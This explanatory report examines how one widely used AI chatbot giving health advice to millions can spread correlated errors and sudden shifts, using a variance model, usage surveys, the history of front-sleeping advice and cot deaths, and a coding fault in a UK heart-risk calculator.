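# When One AI Model Advises Millions: Shared Errors and Sudden Shifts in Health Behaviour

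## What changes when millions take health advice from one source

People have long taken health advice from shared sources. Thousands of households act on the same health ministry leaflet or newspaper warning about a drug, and a generation of doctors learns from the same textbook. AI chatbots are the latest such source. ChatGPT alone answers health questions from hundreds of millions of people a week, using a small number of models. If one of those models is wrong about a symptom or a dose, many people can make the same mistake at the same time. When its developer changes the model, the advice can change for all of them within days.

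Homogenised advice is advice that varies less between people than it would if they consulted many independent advisers. It can be excellent. If every pharmacist in a country gives the same correct dose for a child's fever, nobody gains from variety. Whether it does harm depends on how often the shared source is wrong compared with the sources people would otherwise have consulted, and on what happens when many people act on the same mistake together.

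### Chatbots, models and defaults

A chatbot is a program that people write or speak to in ordinary language. It runs on a language model, a very large set of numbers that a company has adjusted using enormous amounts of text until the program can produce a sensible reply. The chatbot keeps its name for years while the company replaces the model underneath. A model version is one release, such as GPT-5.5 Instant. The company also writes standing instructions that accompany each conversation, and it may let the model look things up on the web. A model update is a change that alters a deployed model's answers, whether the change is to the model, its instructions or the sources it retrieves.

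The default model is the version a service gives to users who don't choose one. Most people never think about this choice, and some do not have it. The menu for picking a model came with ChatGPT's paid plans, according to OpenAI's help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. When OpenAI made GPT-5.5 Instant the default in May 2026, its *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) described the Instant model as the "daily driver for hundreds of millions of people". The default changes often. In August, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* announced that GPT-5.6 Luna would take over for users of the free plan and the low-priced Go plan, while Plus and Pro subscribers got an updated GPT-5.6 Sol. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*, reported another change on 24 November. So at any moment ChatGPT's users are spread across a few models, and the largest group uses whatever the free plan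 provides.

Other companies' chatbots add some variety, though less than the number of brands suggests. In Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups*, 44% of US adults surveyed in February 2026 said they ever used ChatGPT, compared with 24% for Google's Gemini, 17% for Microsoft's Copilot and 14% for Meta AI. Health use looks even more concentrated. EMARKETER's *OpenAI's broader 'Health in ChatGPT' rollout tests consumer trust in AI* cites the market research firm's own January 2026 survey, in which 84% of people who used AI for health information used ChatGPT and 49% used Gemini, so at least 33% used both. Researchers call the extreme case algorithmic monoculture, in which many decisions of one kind rest on the same algorithm or very similar ones, and have built formal models of it.

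### How many people ask, and how many rely on the answer

The largest figures come from OpenAI itself. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* describes a report that OpenAI gave the news outlet in January 2026. According to the report, more than 40 million people worldwide used ChatGPT for health information every day, and more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages concerned health care. The same month, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* put the weekly number of people at over 230 million, based on an analysis of de-identified conversations. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) repeated that figure in June, but five weeks later OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gave a figure of more than 300 million. The June figure was therefore probably an old one, and the rise took place over half a year rather than five weeks.

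The daily and weekly counts are consistent. Forty million people a day is 280 million person-days a week, or about 1.2 days for each of the 230 million weekly users. Most of these users therefore asked the chatbot a health question on only one day that week. The counts may be somewhat high, since a person with two accounts or two devices can be counted twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* pointed out this weakness in OpenAI's general audience figures in December 2026.

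Independent surveys do not depend on OpenAI's logs, but they cover only the US. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports that 34% of 3,488 US adults surveyed between 22 and 28 June 2026 had ever used a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults had used one to work out what was causing symptoms, 20% to understand lab results and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those 65 and over, so the age group with the most illness uses chatbots least. Other polls found similar overall shares. West Health (2026), working with the pollster Gallup in the last months of 2025, found that one adult in four used AI for health. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found in its February and March poll that 32% had asked an AI tool about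 physical or mental health in the past year. These figures leave out people who read an AI-written summary at the top of a search page without looking for one.

Using a chatbot, however, does not always mean relying on it. People rely on a chatbot when they act, or decide not to act, because of its answer and without anyone else checking it. A wrong answer leads to a wrong act only when someone relies on it, and the surveys measure reliance badly. In a later poll, from May, KFF (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before, while 71% did so "occasionally" or never. When YouGov, a polling company, asked where people turn first, 8% named AI tools, 24% a search engine and 22% a health professional. In KFF's winter poll, 80% of adults had asked a professional about their health in the past year, far more than had asked a chatbot.

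The closest measure of reliance comes from the same winter poll, in which 58% of people who had used AI for physical health said they followed up with a doctor or other provider, compared with only 42% of those who had used it for mental health. Since 29% of adults had used AI for physical health, roughly one adult in eight had asked about it and not followed up. This is a loose upper bound on reliance, because someone who asks how long a cold lasts has no reason to see a provider. A smaller but more worrying group asks the chatbot whether they need a doctor. When the chatbot wrongly answers no, they never reach the professional who might have caught the mistake. Neither Pew nor KFF reports how many people followed the chatbot's advice.

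### The same average, a wider spread

Errors are correlated when they tend to occur together, so if one person gets wrong advice, others are more likely to get wrong advice too. A small model shows which outcomes correlated errors affect.

Suppose N people ask the same health question in the same week, and each has a probability p of getting wrong advice. The number who get wrong advice, X, has an expected value of Np. This holds whether or not their errors are related, because expected values add up either way. If a million people each face a 1% chance of wrong advice, an average of 10,000 will get it that week, whether they consult a million separate doctors or one AI model.

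The spread around that average is another matter. Statisticians measure it with the variance, and the variance of a sum has two parts: the variance of each person's outcome, which is p(1 − p), and the covariance of every pair. Let ρ be the error correlation between any two people, running from 0, when their errors are independent, to 1, when they are all wrong or all right together. Each pair then contributes a covariance of ρp(1 − p), and there are N(N − 1) ordered pairs. Adding everything gives

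Var(X) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is the typical distance from the average. For N = 1,000,000 and p = 0.01, the formula gives the following.

| Error correlation ρ | Expected number wrong | Standard deviation | Number of independent people with the same relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | about 100 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 10,000 | about 3,100 | about 1,000 |
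| 0.1 | 10,000 | about 31,000 | about 10 |
| 1 | 10,000 | about 99,500 | 1 |

With independent errors, the number of people who get wrong advice falls between 9,700 and 10,300 in nearly every week. At ρ = 1, everybody gets wrong advice in one week out of 100, and nobody does in the other 99. The last column divides N by the bracket in the formula, which gives the number of independent people whose share of wrong answers would vary as much. At ρ = 0.1, the share among a million users varies as much as it would among ten independent people. Even a correlation of 0.001, which few studies could detect, multiplies the standard deviation by about thirty, because a million people form so many pairs.

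The correlation alone does not determine how many errors occur in a bad week. Suppose that errors are independent in nine weeks out of ten, and that in the tenth everyone receives the same answer, which has a 1% chance of being wrong. Then ρ = 0.1, and there are about 10,000 errors in most weeks, none in roughly one week in ten, and a million in one week in a thousand. Someone who watched for two years would probably never see a week with a million errors. Smaller, more frequent swings in the error rate could give the same ρ without such extreme weeks.

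Real users of one chatbot fall somewhere between the extremes in the table. They ask different questions, so the relevant N is the number who ask about the same thing, which is far below 300 million. They also phrase the question differently, and the model's replies are partly random. Since July 2026, US users have been able to connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT, which makes the answers more individual still. This variety offers less protection than it appears to, because a model that applies a wrong cut-off to everyone's blood test can repeat the same error in a million personalised replies.

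### When the spread matters

The correlation ρ matters when harm grows faster than the number of people affected, or when correlation removes a way of catching the error. If every wrong answer did the same fixed amount of damage, a planner who cared about total long-run harm could ignore ρ. For example, ten thousand upset stomachs a week add up to the same total as a million every hundredth week.

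Hospital capacity is the clearest example. Suppose that each piece of wrong advice sends one person to an emergency department unnecessarily, and that the region's hospitals can absorb 15,000 extra visits a week. If errors are independent, that limit is fifty standard deviations above the average number of extra visits, so in practice the hospitals never reach it. If errors are fully shared, a million people arrive in one week out of a hundred, and the hospitals turn away 985,000 of them. That averages 9,850 people turned away per week, compared with none when errors are independent, even though the error rate is the same. Drug supply works the same way. Pharmacies stock for ordinary demand, so if a chatbot tells many people that a common medicine helps with some new complaint, the medicine runs out for patients who depend on it, including those who have never used a chatbot.

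Infectious disease has a different kind of threshold. In the standard textbook model, if each case would infect R others in a population without immunity, an outbreak cannot take off once a share 1 − 1/R of people are immune. With R = 10, the threshold is 90%. If 95% of people would accept an effective vaccine and bad advice puts off 1% of them each year, for unrelated reasons, coverage falls to about 94% and an outbreak still cannot take off. If the average stays the same but a single mistaken answer puts off a tenth of them one year in ten, coverage drops below 86% in that year. The disease can then spread, including to people who received good advice or are too young for the vaccine.

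Some errors come to light only because advisers disagree. A patient who hears one thing from a chatbot and another from a pharmacist has a reason to look further. If each adviser is wrong with probability p, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both are wrong is p² + ρp(1 − p). At p = 0.01, when the first adviser is wrong, an independent second adviser is also wrong about one time in a hundred. This rises to about eleven times in a hundred at ρ = 0.1, and to every time at ρ = 1. Asking the same model again in a new conversation may therefore feel like getting a second opinion but offer little of the protection. Asking a different chatbot helps only to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Differences in advice also matter for research. If every region follows the same advice, researchers have no differently advised region for comparison, and a small rise in a rare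 illness looks normal.

The 58% who followed up with a doctor got a less independent second opinion if the doctor consulted the same model. OpenAI offers a version for doctors, ChatGPT for Clinicians. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports an American Medical Association finding that 66% of physicians used AI for at least one purpose in 2024, up from 38% the year before. That figure covers every kind of AI tool, so the share of doctors who check a patient's chatbot answer against the same model must be lower. It also predates most of the growth in patients' own use.

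### When sharing helps

A common source also has advantages over scattered advisers, and the most important is that its errors can be corrected in one place. If 10,000 people get wrong advice from 10,000 different doctors, relatives and websites, each source has to be corrected separately, but a company that learns of a fault in its model can correct it for everyone who asks from then on. The company may also learn of the fault sooner. If one wrongly advised person in 10,000 complains, an error that reaches a million people produces about a hundred complaints about the same fault, while 10,000 unrelated errors that each reach one person produce about one complaint in total.

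OpenAI reported in June 2026 that the share of ChatGPT's health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue had fallen by 71% in two months. Retraining doctors or correcting websites could not realistically reduce errors that quickly. However, the figure comes from OpenAI's own automated monitors, and a monitor that relies on the same false information as ChatGPT will not flag the resulting error.

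This limits the argument from repair, because some errors are harder to detect than others. A tenfold overdose puts people in hospital within hours, and the more people it reaches, the sooner somebody traces the cause. Other errors raise a small risk slightly, or do their damage years later. Even a large number of victims is not enough to reveal these errors unless there are people who received different advice to compare them with.

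The shared adviser may also give better advice than people's other sources, which would lower p and the expected number of errors. OpenAI asked physicians to answer representative health conversations with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel of physicians rated their answers below those of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI was testing its own product, and the panel judged written replies, not patient outcomes. Still, a physician with unlimited time is a demanding standard, and many users had no comparable help. About one in five AI health users in KFF's winter poll said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason they asked AI, and about as many cited not having a regular provider or not being able to get an appointment. Without AI, these users might have turned to a search engine or a relative, or gone without advice.

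A shared adviser can make fewer errors than independent advisers and still do more harm, because its errors reach everyone at once. In the emergency department example, if one shared adviser that is wrong 0.5% of the time replaces independent advisers that are each wrong 1% of the time, the average number of wrongly advised people falls from 10,000 to 5,000 a week. But all of those 5,000 now fall in weeks when the hospitals are overwhelmed, and about 4,925 of them are turned away. The shared adviser still does less harm in total unless being turned away is more than about twice as harmful as a needless visit. It is therefore clearly better for a rash or a sore throat, but may be worse for chest pain or for a drug that some patients cannot live without.

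### Lasting errors and sudden changes

Shared advice can do harm on two timescales. A lasting shared error is a mistake that many people receive for a long time. Its total harm is the yearly harm multiplied by the years until someone notices, though it may not strain any hospital in any given week. A sudden shared change happens when what a large population hears shifts in the same direction within days. A model update, a press conference or a warning letter to doctors can cause one. If an update led one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 300 million weekly health users to change a single decision, 300,000 people would do so in the same week.

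A sudden change in a model's advice can cause harm even when the new advice is correct. If a model starts recommending a drug in short supply, pharmacies can run out just as quickly whether the recommendation is right or wrong. An update that corrects a lasting error can also lead many people to seek a test at once. The harm in these cases comes from the timing, so releasing the update to one group of users at a time would prevent much of it. A gradual release would not help with a lasting error that nobody has found.

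Researchers need different methods to study sudden changes and lasting errors. A sudden change has a date, so they can use an interrupted time series, a study that projects the trend from before an event and compares it with what followed. This works well when the change is sharp and nothing else that could explain it happened in the same month. A lasting error often has no useful date, or began so long ago that no good records exist from before it. The best hope then is a natural experiment, which relies on an accident of history or geography instead of random assignment, such as a country that never adopted the advice or a region where doctors went on teaching something else.

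## Infant sleeping position and the advice to lay babies on their front

From the mid-1950s to the late 1980s, many childcare books, doctors and nurses in Western countries told parents to lay babies on their front to sleep. The advice raised the risk of sudden infant death syndrome (SIDS), or cot death, which is the sudden death of a baby under one year old that remains unexplained after an autopsy and an investigation. Researchers have since reconstructed what the books advised in each decade and what the evidence showed at the time, so the case clearly shows how a shared error can last.

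### How front sleeping became standard advice

Parents were warned against laying babies on their front a decade before the advice to do so became common. In 1944 a New York pathologist, Abramson, reported that two-thirds of the babies who had apparently suffocated lay face down, and a short health campaign followed. In 1945 a paediatrician, Woolley, covered babies' faces with layers of blankets or a rubber sheet and found that the oxygen in the air they breathed fell only under the rubber sheet. He also objected that talk of suffocation made parents feel guilty. Gilbert, Salanti and colleagues (2005) recount this episode in *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* and trace the advice in 83 books and pamphlets available in Britain between 1940 and 2002. One text recommended the front in 1943. From 1954 to 1988 a substantial share did, although many also favoured the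 side or the back.

Benjamin Spock, the American paediatrician who wrote *Baby and Child Care*, was the best-known convert to front sleeping. He recommended that babies sleep on their backs in his 1955 edition and on their fronts in 1956. In the 1958 edition he argued that a baby who vomits while lying on his back is "more likely to choke on the vomitus", and that a baby who always turns his head the same way may flatten one side of it. He therefore thought it "preferable to accustom a baby to sleeping on his stomach from the start" (quoted in Testing Treatments, *Advice on babies' sleeping position*).

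Spock was right that babies who sleep on their backs are more likely to develop a flattened head. *Sleeping Position*, an evidence summary from the British cot death charity the Lullaby Trust, reports that back sleeping roughly doubles the risk, though the flattening is usually harmless. No research has confirmed the fear that babies on their backs will choke. The argument sounded sensible, but nobody had tested it on healthy babies at home.

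Doctors also had their own reasons for recommending the front position. Högberg and Bergström (1997), in *Läkarråd ökade risken för plötslig spädbarnsdöd* ("Doctors' advice raised the risk of sudden infant death"), trace one of them to the Second World War and the Korean War, when medics laid unconscious soldiers half on their front to keep them from choking. Swedish medical students in the 1960s learned that the same position suited babies, who often vomit. Studies of premature babies in that decade also found less reflux and better sleep in babies laid on their front. In 1971 two paediatricians presented the benefits at a congress in Vienna. According to the British maternity charity AIMS, Dutch colleagues went home convinced, the press repeated the case the next year and mothers switched. *Public Health Policy at Scale* (Altındağ, Greve and Tekin, 2022) describes how hospitals often laid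 premature babies on their front and how most parents in Denmark continued the practice at home.

### What the studies had found by 1970

Gilbert and her co-authors also searched for every study that compared the sleeping positions of babies who died of SIDS with those of healthy babies from the same community. They scanned 2,897 abstracts and kept 40 studies. Nearly all were case-control studies, in which researchers start with the babies who died and then look for living babies to compare them with.

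Such a study yields an odds ratio. Suppose 60 of the babies who died slept on their front and 40 on their back, so the odds of front sleeping were 60 to 40, or 1.5. If 40 of the living babies slept on their front and 80 on their back, their odds were 0.5. The odds ratio is 1.5 divided by 0.5, or 3. When deaths are rare, this is close to the ratio of the risks, so a baby on its front would be about three times as likely to die as one on its back.

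Gilbert and colleagues used a cumulative meta-analysis to find out when the evidence emerged. A meta-analysis pools several studies into one estimate, giving more weight to the more precise ones. A cumulative meta-analysis adds the studies in order of publication and recalculates the estimate after each, which shows when the result first became hard to explain by chance. For front sleeping compared with back sleeping, that happened in 1970, after only two studies. The pooled odds ratio was 2.93, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 1.15 to 7.47. The interval only just excludes 1, which would mean no difference.

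That was weak evidence for changing advice. Few babies in either study slept on their front; in the Northern Irish one, it was 4% of the healthy babies. Carpenter published the London study in 1965, but separate results for front and back did not appear in print until 1972, and then only in a chart. Gilbert's team got the exact numbers from Carpenter, so a reader in 1970 could not have calculated the odds ratio of 2.93. When the team compared the front with all other positions, the result became statistically significant only in 1986, with five studies and an odds ratio of 3.00 (1.69 to 5.31). Doctors in the 1970s therefore missed a warning that should have led somebody to run a larger study, but they did not ignore proof.

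### Why the error lasted

Few people who gave the advice could have noticed the harm. SIDS killed roughly two babies in a thousand. If half of all babies slept on their front and tripled their risk by doing so, about three in a thousand front sleepers would die, compared with one in a thousand back sleepers. A nurse who advised a hundred families a year would then see three deaths in ten years instead of one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The advice also seemed to work every night, because babies sleep longer on their front. Gilbert's team thought this was probably because the position makes babies harder to rouse and weakens their control of breathing and circulation, so the longer sleep that parents noticed may have been part of the danger.

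Researchers were slow as well. Between 1970 and 1986 nobody published a study of sleeping position and SIDS, although several teams were collecting the data. Froggatt, who had run the Northern Irish study, doubted his own result because it held for the babies' usual position but not for the position in which they died. In 1972 Bergman, an American researcher, reported that 85% of SIDS babies in a large study lay on their front, and asserted without comparison data that other babies slept the same way. Even a study designed to avoid these weaknesses had few deaths to analyse. *Prospective cohort study of prone sleeping position and sudden infant death syndrome* (Dwyer, Ponsonby and colleagues, 1991) followed 3,110 high-risk babies in Tasmania, born over more than two years. Twenty-three died of SIDS, and the researchers knew the sleeping position of 15.

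Shared advice made the problem worse by leaving fewer babies who slept in other positions for comparison. A study might compare 100 babies who died with 100 who lived, in a place where front sleeping triples the odds of death. How much researchers can learn from it depends on how many families ignore the advice.

| Share of living babies who sleep on their front | Back sleepers among all 200 babies | 95% interval around the odds ratio of 3 |
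|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 75 | 1.6 to 5.5 |
| 80% | about 28 | 1.2 to 7.3 |
| 95% | about 7 | 0.5 to 17 |
| 100% | none | no estimate possible |

If 95% of parents follow the advice, the study cannot distinguish a tripled risk from no increase in risk, and if all of them do, it has no comparison group. Formal models of algorithmic monoculture represent this as a loss of exploration.

Practice never became that uniform. Among healthy babies, 72% slept on their front in an American study from the late 1970s and 62% in a Dutch one from the 1980s. Families who follow health advice tend to be better off and already at lower risk, so once front sleeping was recommended, the babies on their backs came disproportionately from poorer, higher-risk homes. Their extra deaths made back sleeping look less safe than it was. Gilbert and colleagues call this the "healthy adopter" effect. In studies from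 before the advice changed, the pooled odds ratio for front against back was 2.95. It was 6.91 in later studies, when the families who ignored advice were the ones still laying babies on their front. Part of that increase may be due to bereaved parents reporting sleeping position differently after hearing the warnings.

Careful study design could even hide the effect of sleeping position. Researchers often match each baby who died with living babies from the same hospital and ethnic group, to limit other differences between the two groups. But families who use the same hospital also receive the same advice. In a closely matched study in southern California, 67% of the babies who died had slept on their front, compared with 68% of the living babies.

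### The reversal and the fall in deaths

The Netherlands changed first, after a Dutch paediatrician gave a widely reported talk on sleeping position in 1987. According to Högberg and Bergström, the share of Dutch babies sleeping on their front fell from about half to 19% in a year, and SIDS deaths fell by 40%. In the English county of Avon, Peter Fleming and his team found that 93% of the babies who died had slept on their front, compared with 58% of the others. When he presented the first results in March 1989, fellow specialists could not believe that something so simple mattered so much, according to *Back to sleep*, a profile kept by News Sniffer. He returned to Bristol to run a larger study, but health workers who knew of his findings were already telling all new mothers to lay their babies on their backs, so the comparison group had begun to disappear.

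Britain and Denmark launched national campaigns in late 1991. The American Academy of Pediatrics changed its recommendation in 1992, but the US had no publicity campaign until 1994. Dwyer and Ponsonby (1996) report in *Sudden infant death syndrome* that SIDS fell by two-thirds in England and Wales between 1989 and 1993, and by half or more in several other countries.

Gilbert's team used this fall to estimate how many babies had died because of the old advice. They assumed that without it, the death rate after the first month of life in England and Wales would have stayed at 0.6 per thousand births, the level in the year after the campaign. Between 1974 and 1991 there were 11,000 more deaths than there would have been at that rate, or nearly 12 a week. For the US, the rest of Europe and Australasia, they put the figure at 50,000 or more. These estimates are crude, as the team acknowledged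 for England and Wales, because they attribute the whole difference to sleeping position. Calling all of these deaths preventable also assumes that a review in 1970 would have changed what parents did almost at once.

### Other explanations for the fall

Changes in how doctors label deaths can make SIDS appear to rise or fall. Britain made it a registrable cause of death only in 1971, and Altındağ and colleagues attribute most of Denmark's earlier rise to better classification. Relabelling alone would not reduce total deaths, but when SIDS later fell in New Zealand, deaths from all causes between one month and one year fell too, according to Centre for Public Impact's *National SIDS Prevention Programme*. In the US, a combined category of SIDS, accidental suffocation in bed and unknown causes fell by 44.6% between 1990 and 1998, according to Sleep Review's *Sudden unexpected infant death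 rates vary widely*.

Denmark offers the clearest test, because the advice there changed abruptly and nurses visited nearly every new family. Altındağ, Greve and Tekin used a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one trend to births before the end of 1991 and another to births after it, then measured the jump between them. Infant mortality from all causes dropped by 17.2%, or roughly 12 to 13 deaths per 10,000 births, and the fall in SIDS and unexplained deaths accounted for all of it. Because the total fell, the drop cannot be explained by doctors recording SIDS deaths under other causes. The campaign also warned about smoking and overheating, but only about half of parents had heard those warnings, while almost all knew the advice about sleeping position.

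Falling maternal smoking is a poor explanation for the sudden drop, since smoking among mothers stayed the same while SIDS fell in England, but it is a better one for the slower decline that followed. Avon can be used to check how much sleeping position mattered, because parents there changed before the national campaign. Wigfield, Fleming and colleagues (1992), in *Can the fall in Avon's sudden infant death rate be explained*, found that front sleeping had dropped from 58% to 28%. That change alone should have cut deaths from 3.5 to 2.0 per thousand births, and the actual rate was 1.7. In Tasmania, an analysis of more than 30 factors attributed 70% of the decline to reduced front sleeping. If the same share held in England and Wales, the 11,000 deaths would become about 7,700. Other causes mattered more later on. In New Zealand, SIDS fell by a further 63% between 1993 and 2004, and *The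 continuing decline in SIDS mortality* estimates that the spread of back sleeping could explain a fall of 39% to 48%.

The timing of the peak is harder to reconcile with the campaigns. Müller-Nordhorn, Schneider and colleagues smoothed the death rates of 29 countries in *International time trends in sudden unexpected infant death, 1969–2012* (2020) and found that many had peaked years before the campaigns, including the US in 1980, the Netherlands in 1982, and England and Wales in 1985. This is partly because a smoothed curve starts to fall before a sudden drop in the data, but smoothing cannot explain a decade of decline in the US that no campaign caused. Whooping cough vaccination, which some studies link to a lower risk of SIDS, also recovered in several countries in the late 1980s. Even so, in the group of countries with the highest rates, deaths roughly halved between 1990 and 1995,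 just as parents stopped laying babies on their front. The old advice clearly killed many babies, but the total could be thousands lower than usually estimated.

### One author or many

The advice to lay babies on their front came from several sources, though popular accounts tend to blame Dr. Spock. The figure in the title of RealClearWire's *Did Dr. Spock's Parenting Advice Kill 60,000 Babies?* (2026) matches the sum of Gilbert's two estimates, which cover Europe, North America and Australasia regardless of what parents there had read. Spock's editions make up only a handful of the 83 British texts, and another author had recommended front sleeping 13 years before he did. In Germany, Mau's *Infants should be raised in the prone position* (1969) made a medical case to doctors. The Dutch switch to front sleeping followed a congress. Sweden's 1959 edition of Spock mostly told parents to let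 the baby choose, and official Swedish booklets were no firmer. Högberg and Bergström found no official circular promoting the position, and no article promoting it in the country's main medical journal between 1964 and 1978. They concluded that doctors had probably passed the advice to nurses by word of mouth.

These sources were still far from independent. Many authors repeated Spock's arguments, and hospital practice rested on the same untested fear of choking. A mother who checked his book against her nurse and the maternity ward could get the same advice from all three without getting independent opinions. In the earlier model's terms, their errors had a high ρ even though no single author controlled them. A chatbot trained on the childcare books of 1975 would probably have passed on the same reasons, since so many of them gave those reasons. Högberg and Bergström (2000), in *Suffocated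 prone*, trace the underlying mistake to turning a routine for patients into advice for everyone.

Some people disagreed with the advice to lay babies on their front. One British book warned in 1953 that front sleeping could suffocate a baby, and another in 1966 called it an "American fashion". In 1965 Bergström himself left his baby son asleep on his front in a pram outside a shop in Umeå, and an older woman rushed in to raise the alarm. Because some families and advisers continued to reject front sleeping, researchers still had back sleepers to study in the 1980s.

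However, a loose consensus was slow to correct. The last of the British texts to favour front sleeping dates from 1988, but the books did not consistently recommend back sleeping until 1995. Other countries moved at different speeds, and McKee, Fulop and colleagues (1996), in *Preventing sudden infant deaths*, found that some had still not mounted a major campaign. A central source could act faster. In Danish families with more than one child, the health board, which had previously recommended front sleeping, had reduced it by 38 percentage points, to about 13%, by 1993.

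## A shared heart-risk calculator, its hidden error and its planned replacement

A formula can be a shared source of medical advice too. Family doctors (GPs) in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) use one to decide whether to offer a healthy patient a statin, a cheap drug that lowers cholesterol. For about seven years, the version in one widely used computer system gave some patients the wrong heart-risk score. American doctors had a different formula, which their professional bodies have replaced. Because that change was planned, researchers could work out beforehand whose treatment would change.

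### From a ten-year risk to a prescription

QRISK2 estimates a person's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. It combines 15 facts about the patient, including age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, ethnicity and certain diagnoses. A score of 12% means about 12 in 100 people with the same characteristics would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. QRISK2 came out in 2008, and its developers have recalibrated it every year since to reflect changes in the population, according to *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms*, the paper that describes its successor.

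The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes treatment guidance for England, used this estimate to set a threshold for prescribing. Until July 2014 it recommended statins to people with a ten-year risk of at least 20%. It then lowered the threshold to 10% for people if changes in diet and exercise had not worked or were unsuitable. It also told GPs to use only the QRISK2 calculator for patients up to the age of 84.

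The benefit of a statin rises with the patient's risk, but it does not jump at 10%. Pulse, a magazine for GPs, reported NICE's later estimates that if 1,000 people took a statin, about 20 would avoid heart disease or a stroke if their ten-year risk was 5%, 40 if it was 10% and 70 if it was 20%. A patient at 9.9% therefore gains almost as much as one at 10.1%. NICE set the threshold where it judged the benefit worth the cost and side effects. Since 2023, its guidance has let GPs prescribe below 10% to patients who want a statin.

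### Wrong codes in a sound formula

The fault lay in SystmOne, a record system that the software company TPP supplies to about 2,600 practices. The regulator estimated that the fault could have affected 35% of practices, according to Management in Practice's *Computer bug affects patients' medication doses* (2016). TPP had built QRISK2 into SystmOne so that the calculator could fill in its form from the patient's record. SystmOne stored each diagnosis as a code, but QRISK2 used a different set of codes, so the calculator needed a table to match the two.

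That table contained mistakes. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP "fixed" but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports that TPP said some codes were already missing before it added the calculator to SystmOne, and that errors in matching the rest made the problem worse. A patient's score comes out too low if such a table lacks their code for a disease such as rheumatoid arthritis, and too high if it matches a harmless code to a disease. The formula was sound, so GPs who cleared the form and typed in the patient's details got the right score, as did GPs with other record systems.

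Testing the formula could not have revealed this error. In *Computer Bugs in Hospitals*, computer scientists Thomas and Thimbleby (2018) point out that researchers had validated QRISK2 assuming that all its inputs were correct. Nobody had validated the calculator as GPs used it. Its published code did not check the inputs and gave them unexplained short names such as "rati" and "surv".

Like the nurses who recommended front sleeping, each GP saw too few cases to notice the fault. Another practice using SystmOne would have calculated the same wrong score from the same record.

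TPP discovered the error. NHS England's letter to practices, reprinted in Pulse's *In full*, dates the discovery to April 2016 but does not explain how TPP made it. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical software in the UK, heard of the problem on 26 April and wrote to GPs on 11 May. GP leaders told Pulse that SystmOne had already been showing pop-up warnings of possible inaccuracy for some months, which is hard to reconcile with a discovery in April. TPP disabled the calculator in the week of 11 May on the MHRA's orders and restored a corrected version in June.

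In the meantime, GPs could use the calculator on the QRISK website, which did not share the fault but had others. When Thomas and Thimbleby tried it in 2016, it accepted invalid numbers with two decimal points. In a later version, pressing the reset button produced a risk of 12.3%, because the form reset to the details of a 64-year-old white non-smoker. A GP who pressed it by accident would have seen a score high enough for a statin. In October 2025 NICE removed the reference to the online version of QRISK3 from its 2023 guideline because health professionals should not use that version for direct patient care, according to the guideline's change log, *Update information*.

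### Which wrong scores changed treatment

A wrong score changes the recommended treatment only if it and the true score fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The four invented patients below all have scores that are wrong by four percentage points. NICE changed its threshold while the fault was present, so the table gives the result under both the old and new thresholds.

| Patient | True risk | Score shown | Threshold of 20% (until July 2014) | Threshold of 10% (from July 2014) |
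|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 12% | 8% | No statin offered, as with the true score | Misses the offer of a statin |
| Brian | 25% | 21% | Statin offered, as with the true score | Statin offered, as with the true score |
| Carol | 22% | 18% | Misses the offer of a statin | Statin offered, as with the true score |
| David | 7% | 11% | No statin offered, as with the true score | Gets an offer he should not have had |

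The error in Brian's risk score never affects his treatment. The error in Anna's made no difference for years but began to matter when NICE lowered the threshold, although neither her health nor the software had changed.

The number of changed treatments depends on the size of the error and how many people have scores near the threshold. If there are 10,000 patients for each percentage point of risk in that range, about 5,000 miss an offer of treatment when every score is half a point too low, and about 40,000 when every score is four points too low. A small average error can therefore still lead to many wrong treatment decisions. NHS England similarly wrote in its letter that the average gap between old and new scores was fairly small, and that the main danger was to patients whose score had crossed a threshold.

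It is unclear how many patients were affected. TPP put the total at 260,000 to 270,000, or about 100 per practice, and said that only a "handful" had crossed a treatment threshold and would need to see their GP again. But Pulse reported that NHS England expected a significant minority to need an appointment or new tests. NHS England also told Pulse in 2017 that the total was closer to 300,000.

The MHRA (2016) concluded that the overall risk to the affected patients was low, but its statement gives no estimate of heart attacks or strokes. A low risk to each patient can still mean many cases across a large population. If five patients in each of the 2,600 practices missed out on a statin they would have taken, and each had a ten-year risk of 10%, then by NICE's estimates statins would have prevented heart disease or a stroke in about 520 of these 13,000 people over ten years. The real number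 could be much lower, since many people decline statins and the fault lasted less than ten years for most patients. No hospital would have seen a surge in cases, because the calculator overestimated risk for some patients and underestimated it for others, and the harm was spread over years.

### Tracing the patients

The NHS could look for the affected patients because SystmOne had stored their scores with their names and medical histories. Once TPP had corrected the table, it could rerun the calculator on each record and compare the new score with the old one. If GPs had estimated the risk in their heads, there would have been no old score to compare and no single mistake to correct. A chatbot update leaves no comparable list of affected patients.

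TPP's first lists, in May 2016, went back only to October 2015, according to Pulse. Later lists covered the whole period since 2009. NHS England asked GPs to start with patients who were not on a statin and whose score had risen from below 20% to 20% or more, or who had a condition that called for a statin regardless of their score. GPs were then to review untreated patients whose score had risen from below 10% to between 10% and 20%, followed by patients on statins whose score had fallen below 10%, and finally people with untreated high blood pressure whose risk now exceeded the threshold for treating it.

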